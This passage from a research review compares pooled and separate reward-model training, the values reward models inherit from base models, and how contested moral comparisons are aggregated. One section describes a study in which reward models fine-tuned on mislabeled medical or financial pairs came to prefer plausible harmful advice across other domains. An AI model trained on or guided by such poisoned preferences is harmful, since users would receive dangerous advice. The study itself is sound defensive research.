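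|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | −2.8 | −4.5 | −2.3 | +0.3 | −5.1 | 0.036 | 0.054 |
| Pythia 2.8B | −1.6 | −4.1 | +2.5 | −0.5 | −3.4 | 0.034 | 0.046 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | −1.0 | −2.1 | +1.0 | +4.9 | +0.7 | 0.033 | 0.057 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | −1.4 | −0.9 | −0.6 | +4.9 | −1.6 | 0.028 | 0.056 |

With only 900 to 2,400 test pairs in each dataset, differences of a point or two may be due to chance. Still, pooling clearly hurt the smallest model and had almost no average effect on the two largest. The largest gain was on WebGPT, which has the fewest comparisons (about 17,000) and so should benefit most from data from other domains. Pooling still worsened calibration at larger sizes, and at 13 billion parameters the mixed model's calibration error was twice that of the separate models.

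Averaging the scores of the five separate 7-billion-parameter models gave 58.2 percent accuracy, compared with 70.1 percent for the model trained on the pooled data. Since averaging can be much worse than pooling, a developer who trains separate reward models needs a way to choose the right one for each prompt.

### Reweighting the datasets

To reduce conflicts between the datasets, Zeng and colleagues proposed a method called MORE, which recalculates each dataset's weight for every batch. It chooses non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible:

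$$\lambda = \arg\min_{\lambda}\Big\lVert \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i \Big\rVert^2$$

For example, if two datasets have perpendicular gradients of lengths 1 and 3, the method gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A small step in the combined direction then reduces both losses equally, whereas equal weights would reduce the second loss nine times as fast as the first. To save computation, the method calculates these gradients only for the final layer, which produces the score.

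MORE lowered the mixed model's calibration error at every size (from 0.057 to 0.046 at 7 billion parameters) but barely changed average accuracy in the larger models. The researchers then used the 7-billion-parameter reward models to pick the best of four answers from a chat model, and trained the chat model on the chosen answers. GPT-4 preferred the chat model trained on the MORE reward model's picks in 45 percent of comparisons and the other chat model in 32 percent.

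Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that better calibration produces better policies. But picking the best of four answers depends only on their order. Rescaling all the scores would change the calibration but not the choice, so MORE must also have ranked some answers differently. Calibration matters more in reinforcement learning, where the size of the gaps between scores affects how much the policy changes.

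### Newer tests of transfer

Datasets that developers pool under one name can differ a great deal. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley-Terry models on three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, using 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Qwen. A Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2, scored 79.3 percent on its own test set but only 61.0 percent on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, where a model trained on that half scored 72.6 percent. On average, training on a different dataset from the same category, rather than the one being tested, lowered scores by 5.2 points.

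Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in HH-RLHF's helpfulness half, and the annotators followed different rules. Le and colleagues note that their tests can't separate the effects of these two differences. Even so, a developer who trains a separate model for "helpfulness" may be pooling several standards. The researchers didn't train a model on the combined datasets, so their results can't show whether a pooled model would learn when to apply each standard.

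In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether trained reward models represent several qualities of an answer. Their benchmark, MRMBench, covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, the researchers froze the reward model and trained a small classifier on its internal summary of an answer. A high score means the classifier can recover that quality from the summary.

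No reward model ranked high on all six. One Llama-based model had the best average in the main table and scored 90.9 percent on the easier harmlessness test, but two smaller models beat it on the easier correctness test. Huo and colleagues suggest that the training data may neglect some qualities, or that current training methods may balance them badly, but they tested neither explanation.

The finding is weak evidence against pooling. With six tests and many models, it is unsurprising that no model won overall, and some of the rankings mean little. Five models scored exactly 90.9 percent on the easier complexity test, which suggests that the classifier often predicted the more common label. A reward model can also represent a quality internally without using it in the score. Most importantly, the benchmark has no matched models trained on a single quality, so it can't show that pooling caused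 any of the weaknesses.

### Specialists against a mixture

*RM-OPD*, from October 2026, is the closest test of pooled against separate training. Su and colleagues used 74,000 comparisons in mathematics, code and safety to train judges that write a critique before choosing an answer. A judge earned its main reward when its choice matched the recorded preference. The table shows one 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on RewardBench as the researchers added domains.

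| Training comparisons | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| Mathematics | 68.9 | 96.4 | 91.6 |
| Mathematics and code | 68.0 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.2 | 92.6 | 93.8 |

Training on mathematics comparisons made the model almost 5 points better at judging code before it had trained on any code comparisons. But it also made the model worse at judging safety, and each domain added afterwards lowered accuracy on mathematics. Some of that loss may come from dilution, as in the earlier example of unrelated gradients, and some may come from real conflict between domains.

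The researchers also trained a specialist judge for each domain, then trained a combined judge to imitate the specialists. The combined judge wrote its own critiques, and the specialist for each critique's domain gave feedback on every token. The next table gives average accuracy across the domains for judges that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Benchmark | Three specialists | One judge, mixed training | One judge taught by specialists |
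|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 72.6 | 70.1 | 71.6 |
| RewardBench | 92.0 | 89.1 | 91.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | 73.8 | 61.6 | 69.1 |
| JudgeBench | 69.7 | 57.8 | 69.3 |

Ordinary mixed training did worse than the specialists on all four benchmarks, by about 12 points on two of them. The last column shows that one network could still hold most of what the specialists had learned. Sharing parameters therefore explains only part of the gap, and the training method seems to have mattered at least as much.

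The uneven mix of domains partly explained the combined judge's results. In runs with a second base model, critiques of mathematics supplied 63 percent of the tokens it learned from, and critiques about safety supplied 15 percent. Giving each domain a fixed share of the weight improved code by 3.4 points and safety by 2.5, and lowered mathematics by only 0.1.

These figures somewhat favour specialists, because the benchmark's domain labels always identify the right specialist. With real prompts, a developer would need a classifier to choose one, and it would sometimes be wrong. The results may also apply only partly to Bradley-Terry reward models. These models write no critiques, so long mathematical reasoning can't crowd out safety in the same way.

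The three domains also leave out most questions of taste. On RM-Bench's chat pairs, the judge with mixed training scored 58.1 percent, slightly below the 59.4 percent it scored before training. WorldPM, however, judged chat about as well after learning from votes on a mathematics board as after learning from votes on every topic. Voters on the mathematics board may have favored careful answers in general, a preference that comparisons of right and wrong solutions would capture less well.

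### Harmful preferences that spread

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, also from October 2026, gives the most striking example of one domain changing others. It fine-tuned finished Skywork reward models on 1,000 medical or financial pairs whose labels favoured plausible but harmful advice. One such answer told a worker with credit card debt to give up his employer's pension contributions while he paid off the debt.

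The test used 799 pairs from eight domains, including law, sport and home safety. Before fine-tuning, the Llama-based reward model never scored the harmful answer higher. It did so for 87.6 percent of pairs after training on medical pairs, and for 97.6 percent after training on financial pairs.

Several controls make it less likely that the models had just learned a writing style. The harmful and sound answers were similar in length and amount of hedging. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the training pairs, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the test pairs. The researchers also fine-tuned the same reward model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one. That model preferred the harmful answer in 9.5 percent of test pairs, so the content of the labels caused most of the effect. This control wasn't entirely neutral, since the politer answers also tended to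 be less specific.

The politeness training also shrank the average margin by which sound answers beat harmful ones from 37 points to 3, with a similar drop in all eight domains. If a developer trained policies with the same β before and after, the smaller margin would have about the same effect as making the penalty for drifting 12 times as strong. Harmless training on politeness in medical answers could therefore change how strongly a policy learns from comparisons about law, even where the reward model still ranks the answers correctly.

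The spread also had limits, and the models seem to have learned to prefer plausible bad advice rather than every kind of harm. On eight open-ended questions, such as what the user should do when bored, the model trained on financial pairs preferred the harmful answer 36.9 percent of the time, and the one trained on medical pairs did so 16.9 percent of the time. On RewardBench 2's safety section, their accuracy fell by 6.6 and 11.0 points but remained above 85 percent.

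The experiment shows that comparisons in one domain can reverse a reward model's rankings in another when the two share parameters, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary mixed data. Every training pair marked the harmful answer as preferred, and the researchers included no correctly labelled pairs from other domains. In a normal mixture, sound legal comparisons would counteract bad medical ones in the same training run. Most results come from single runs, and nobody trained a policy on the altered reward models.

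Sharing across domains can also help. If what a network learns about bad medical advice carries over to law, what it learns about good medical advice could too. Checking each domain's labels carefully is more valuable in a pooled reward model, because both mistakes and corrections can spread to other domains.

### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would start with comparisons that people had labeled factual, stylistic or contested. Researchers would then train Bradley-Terry models from the same starting network, changing only the data. If $n$ is the number of comparisons of each kind, they would need four designs.

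| Design | Training data | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | $n$ comparisons of one kind | The baseline for each kind |
| Pooled | $n$ of each kind | Whether adding the other kinds helps or hurts |
| Pooled, with labels | The same, with the kind stated in the prompt | Whether losses come from not knowing which standard applies |
| Separate, with more data | $3n$ of one kind | Whether more data of the same kind helps more than other kinds |

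If the pooled model matched the separate ones, there would be little reason to split the training data. If it did worse but the labels fixed the problem, developers could keep one network and use labels to indicate which standard applies. If the labels didn't help, the researchers could try rebalancing the three kinds of comparison, as Su and colleagues did, before concluding that each kind needs its own network.

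Each kind of comparison would need its own test. Researchers would check factual comparisons against an answer key, including pairs where the wrong answer has the more attractive style. For taste and contested questions, they would compare the model's predicted probabilities with the votes of new annotators. They would also check whether adding factual or stylistic pairs to the training data changed which side of a political question the model scored higher.

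To study how errors spread under realistic conditions, researchers could reverse the labels on 1, 5 or 20 percent of the medical pairs in the pooled data and measure the effect on law and finance. Finally, they would put the margins on a common scale, so that a change in scale didn't look like a change in preferences, and train policies with each reward model.

The four designs require eight reward models, because two of them need a separate model for each kind of comparison. Training each model five times at three network sizes would take 120 runs, not counting any tests with reversed labels. That is a lot, but feasible for small reward models. Le and colleagues' experiments took a total of about 2,400 GPU-hours. The labels would probably cost more than the training, since the researchers would need experts to check the facts and many people to judge each contested pair.

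## What happens to contested moral and political comparisons

Contested comparisons would be the hardest data to obtain for that experiment, because existing datasets contain so few. A pooled reward model's score for an essay on assisted dying must therefore depend mostly on what the network learned from other data, starting with the data used to train the language model it was built from.

### Values inherited from the base model

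*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* describes a test of ten leading reward models, six based on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. The researchers built on exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question. Earlier researchers had used this method with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same comparisons, favoured variants of "Freedom".

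For the ten-model test, the researchers scored only the words in dictionaries that psychologists use to study values. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. They phrased the question in 54 ways, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when it asked for the worst thing, so the models were not just scoring familiar words higher.

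The difference was moderate. In a search of the whole shared vocabulary, the Gemma-based models' ten highest-ranked answers included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3, so they too ranked relationships above achievement. The result was less clear with a second dictionary, because the Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher as answers to both questions. That looks more like a general preference for those words than a value.

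To find the source of the difference, the researchers compared the language models themselves. Rearranging the earlier formula for the best policy gives the reward as $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. Any two language models therefore define a reward, namely the one that would turn the first into the second. If Gemma gives a token probability $p$ and Llama gives it $q$, the researchers score the token as

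$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\ln q - \ln p).$$

The first factor stops tokens that neither model would produce from dominating the ranking. A token with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 scores −0.48, while one that rises from a billionth to a millionth scores almost nothing. For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size. The pretrained models already had the preference for agency or communion words before any training on comparisons.

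The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same comparisons, settings and Bradley-Terry loss for both. With about 77,000 Skywork comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In further runs on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another collection, more data reduced the gap, but mitigating it took about 100,000 comparisons. A model based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and its gap with the others did not close even with the largest dataset. A large gap also remained between two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and it may have preserved the base model's values too.

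These results complicate the case for a separate moral reward model. PRISM supplies only about 58,000 comparisons, so a model trained on PRISM alone might keep more of its base model's values than one trained on a large pooled dataset. But comparisons that directly oppose two values might have more effect per pair. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that widely used preference datasets barely change a chat model's values, because the chosen and rejected answers differ little in the values they express. Synthetic comparisons with a wider gap in values could override the values the model had learned from fine-tuning on example answers.

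Researchers can score every possible one-word answer, but the scores reveal only a little about how a reward model judges full replies. In an essay on assisted dying, the length, tone or argument could outweigh the model's preference for one word. Earlier researchers searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns, though nine tokens is still far shorter than an essay. A Llama-based model might favour an essay that appeals to a patient's freedom over one that appeals to her family's love, but both sides of the debate can make both appeals. The experiments show that the starting network affects a reward model's values, but not which side of a dispute the model will take.

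### What people reward in PRISM

PRISM supplies some of the value-laden comparisons that other datasets lack. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed a sample of 7,978 PRISM conversations held by 1,396 participants. About 31 percent were about the participant's values, 30 percent were about a controversial topic, and the rest could be about anything.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, compared what people reward in PRISM, MultiPref and a sample of 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations. For each pair of answers, a language model judged which one showed more of each of 40 traits, such as politeness. If the two answers differ on a trait in a share $v$ of pairs, and people choose the answer with more of it in a share $a$ of those, then the trait's strength is

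$$(2a-1)\,v.$$

A strength of zero means that the trait is irrelevant to people's choices, and a negative one means that people tend to avoid it.

| The answer... | PRISM | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| is longer | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| is more formal | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| is more polite | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| includes more ethical considerations | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| is more factually correct | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
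| has more structured formatting | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| agrees more with the user | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Length has the highest strength in both PRISM and MultiPref, so PRISM's participants still reward much of what people reward elsewhere. PRISM's low figure for formatting is misleading, because only 20 percent of its pairs differed in formatting, compared with 71 percent in the Arena sample. When the formatting did differ, PRISM's participants chose the more structured answer 73 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for Arena visitors.

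PRISM's participants preferred the answer with more ethical considerations about 64 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for Arena visitors. Subject matter may not fully explain this difference. MultiPref covers general topics, yet its figures for politeness are close to PRISM's, perhaps because both projects recruited their annotators while Arena visitors volunteer. The figures are only correlations, and none of the 40 traits measures which side of a dispute an answer takes.

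Chen and colleagues compared PRISM's ratings of answers to the same prompt. Answers that were one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, while cautionary phrases made almost no difference. The effect of length was 1.7 points larger in conversations about controversial topics. The extra length may not be simple padding, since participants also thought longer answers covered more viewpoints. But a reward model trained on these ratings could learn to reward length itself.

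### What people say they want

PRISM's participants also described in their own words how an AI should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* sorts 1,500 of these descriptions by the values they mention. Truthfulness appears in 49 percent, and no other value in more than 23 percent. Even the people who mentioned truthfulness wanted different things. Some wanted bare facts, some wanted expert consensus or every side of the story, and others wanted unpopular claims they thought "political correctness" suppressed.

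Other wishes conflict. Of the people who mentioned safety guardrails, 65 percent wanted them and 23 percent objected. Many people also attached conditions, such as asking a model never to sound human unless the user requests it. There is some uncertainty in how these wishes were classified, since two people who coded the same descriptions reached only moderate agreement.

The qualities people say they want in a language model don't translate directly into their ratings. Chen and colleagues tested whether participants who rated a quality as more important also gave more weight to text features meant to measure it, such as cautionary phrases for safety. On average they did not, but they did give higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality. People may therefore know what they value but misjudge which features of the text affect their ratings. The measures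 were also crude, because a count of cautionary phrases is a weak guide to whether an answer is safe.

Pooling predicted individual choices surprisingly well. A model that treated all participants alike ordered 65.8 percent of held-out pairs correctly. Adding the most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better pooled model raised it by 1.11. Participants differed in stable ways, but about six conversations each provided too little data to estimate those differences well. A pooled model can therefore be the best available predictor of a person's choice, but its accuracy doesn't settle whether her choice should count the same as everyone else's.

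### Habits carried over from the larger dataset

Mixing PRISM into a much larger general dataset could erase what is distinctive about it. Suppose every pair differs by the same amount in politeness and in nothing else. A developer combines 95,000 pairs in which people choose the politer answer 50.5 percent of the time, as in the Arena sample, with 5,000 in which they choose it 63 percent of the time, as in PRISM. If the reward model has a single weight for politeness, the best fit is

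$$w = \ln\frac{0.511}{0.489} \approx 0.05,$$

compared with 0.53 for the PRISM pairs alone. The model would treat politeness as nearly irrelevant to contested questions because Arena visitors treated it that way when asking about code and recipes. A preference for bullet points could spread in the opposite direction.

Pooling may carry general habits, such as a preference for politeness, into contested questions. This remains an inference, because none of the studies considered here has added a small value-laden dataset to a large general one and measured the result. As supporters of pooling argue, a large network can avoid the problem by giving politeness a different weight on different prompts, but it needs enough contested pairs to learn when to do this.

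The nearest evidence comes from *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026). They trained 25 small reward models on each of two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, leaving each pair out of the training data for five of the models. For each pair, they took the average probability that the models trained on it gave to the correct choice, then subtracted the average for the models trained without it. A large difference means that the models had memorised the pair without learning a rule that covers it.

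On unseen pairs, the models relied heavily on length and on whether an answer complied with the request. When the preferred answer was short or a refusal, they ranked the pair correctly mainly if it had been in the training data. PRISM pairs with answers that took a stance on a divisive political topic tended to fall in the middle on both measures, as expected if different users prefer different stances. Models can therefore rely on crude cues even when about six in ten of a dataset's conversations concern values or controversial topics, so a separate moral model might well do the same.

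### If moral questions have right answers

Losing PRISM's distinctive votes matters only if those votes should count, either as evidence of what is right or as a say in how the model behaves. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, pooling votes on assisted dying might reveal the truth, as it can for the dose of paracetamol. Realism also gives a reason to pool across domains, because a network that learns from easy cases, such as keeping promises, might apply the same principles to harder ones.

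But the conditions of the jury theorem are much harder to check for moral questions. Suppose all annotators have the same chance of being right about assisted dying, and 60 percent of a very large sample choose the essay for legalisation. Each annotator's chance of being right is then either 60 or 40 percent, and we can't tell which from the votes. Unlike the dose of paracetamol, assisted dying has no answer key that both sides accept, and doing well on easy moral cases is weak evidence of competence on hard ones.

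This uncertainty should also affect the policy. If a developer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that her annotators are more often right than wrong about assisted dying, and she began with no view of her own, she should be 70 percent confident in a large majority's choice. But the earlier policy with β = 0.1 would give the majority's essay 58 times as often as the other.

Shared upbringing and culture also make independence doubtful. If any two annotators' votes have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ votes are worth about as much as

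$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand votes are worth about ten. Recruiting from more varied backgrounds would help more than recruiting further people from the same background.

The base model adds another shared source of error. Llama and Gemma were trained on the same comparisons and still ranked freedom and love differently, so those comparisons alone did not determine the models' values. A moral realist would still need some reason to trust the values a network gets from its base model on precise moral questions, even if she replies that "the greatest thing ever" is too vague to have a right answer.

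### If they have none

If no moral answer is correct independently of what people think, the votes express preferences, and the developer has to decide whose preferences count. Elle found that reward models differed greatly in how closely they matched PRISM's participants overall, with scores from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. But on American survey questions, the models were fairly similar in which social groups they matched better or worse, with an average correlation of 0.67 between their rankings. Switching to another reward model would therefore tend to leave many of the same groups poorly represented. Prompting the models to adopt a group's perspective did not solve the problem.

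Even when there is no truth to find, counting every annotator equally is a moral principle that needs a defence. A pooled model doesn't follow this principle consistently, because people who supply more comparisons have more influence. Coyne proposes giving a representative sample authority over such decisions, which at least makes the choice of voters explicit.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel avoids making the decision depend on moral realism. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* summarises his argument that alignment is a political problem, not a metaphysical one, and should ideally use a fair and democratic process to choose its principles. This is attractive because people who disagree about moral truth can still agree on a procedure, but it won't satisfy a realist who thinks the procedure has endorsed a serious wrong.

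Moral realism is therefore a reason to pool contested comparisons only where there is also reason to trust the annotators. Without realism, the developer still has to justify whose votes she pools. These doubts make little practical difference on moral questions where nearly everyone agrees, such as whether to help a user plan a murder, and treating those comparisons separately matters much less.

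### Presenting several positions

A model asked about assisted dying could set out the main positions and leave the user to decide. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, 10 percent of people asked for diverse sources or viewpoints, and 18 percent objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users. A realist who is unsure which side is right can support this approach because it ensures that users see the better argument. Someone who thinks there is no right side can support it because it avoids imposing one group's preference on everyone. A realist who is confident which side is right will object that it gives a mistaken view space it doesn't deserve.

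A response should balance opposing views only on the contested part of a question. One PRISM participant asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the factually correct answers as propaganda. Giving his view equal space would have misled him. An essay on assisted dying should state the date of the Dutch law without hedging and report what is known about how such laws work before setting out the moral positions. If a user asks for a speech in favour of legalisation, a survey of both sides would not fulfil the request.

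Ordinary comparisons may not teach a model to treat contested questions fairly. When PRISM's participants later chose between two answers from the same language model, phrases that introduce other viewpoints had almost no effect on their ratings, but length still had an effect. A reward model trained on such choices could learn to favor long answers even if they are not especially fair.

A developer could instead ask supporters and opponents of legalisation separately whether an essay presents their view fairly, and use the lower of the two approval rates as its score. Suppose 90 percent of supporters and 30 percent of opponents call one essay fair, while 58 percent of each group call a second essay fair. If the groups are the same size, the first essay wins on average approval, 60 to 58, but the second wins on the lower rate, 58 to 30. This method needs a record of each annotator's position,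 which anonymous comparisons don't contain. Someone must also decide which positions deserve their own group.
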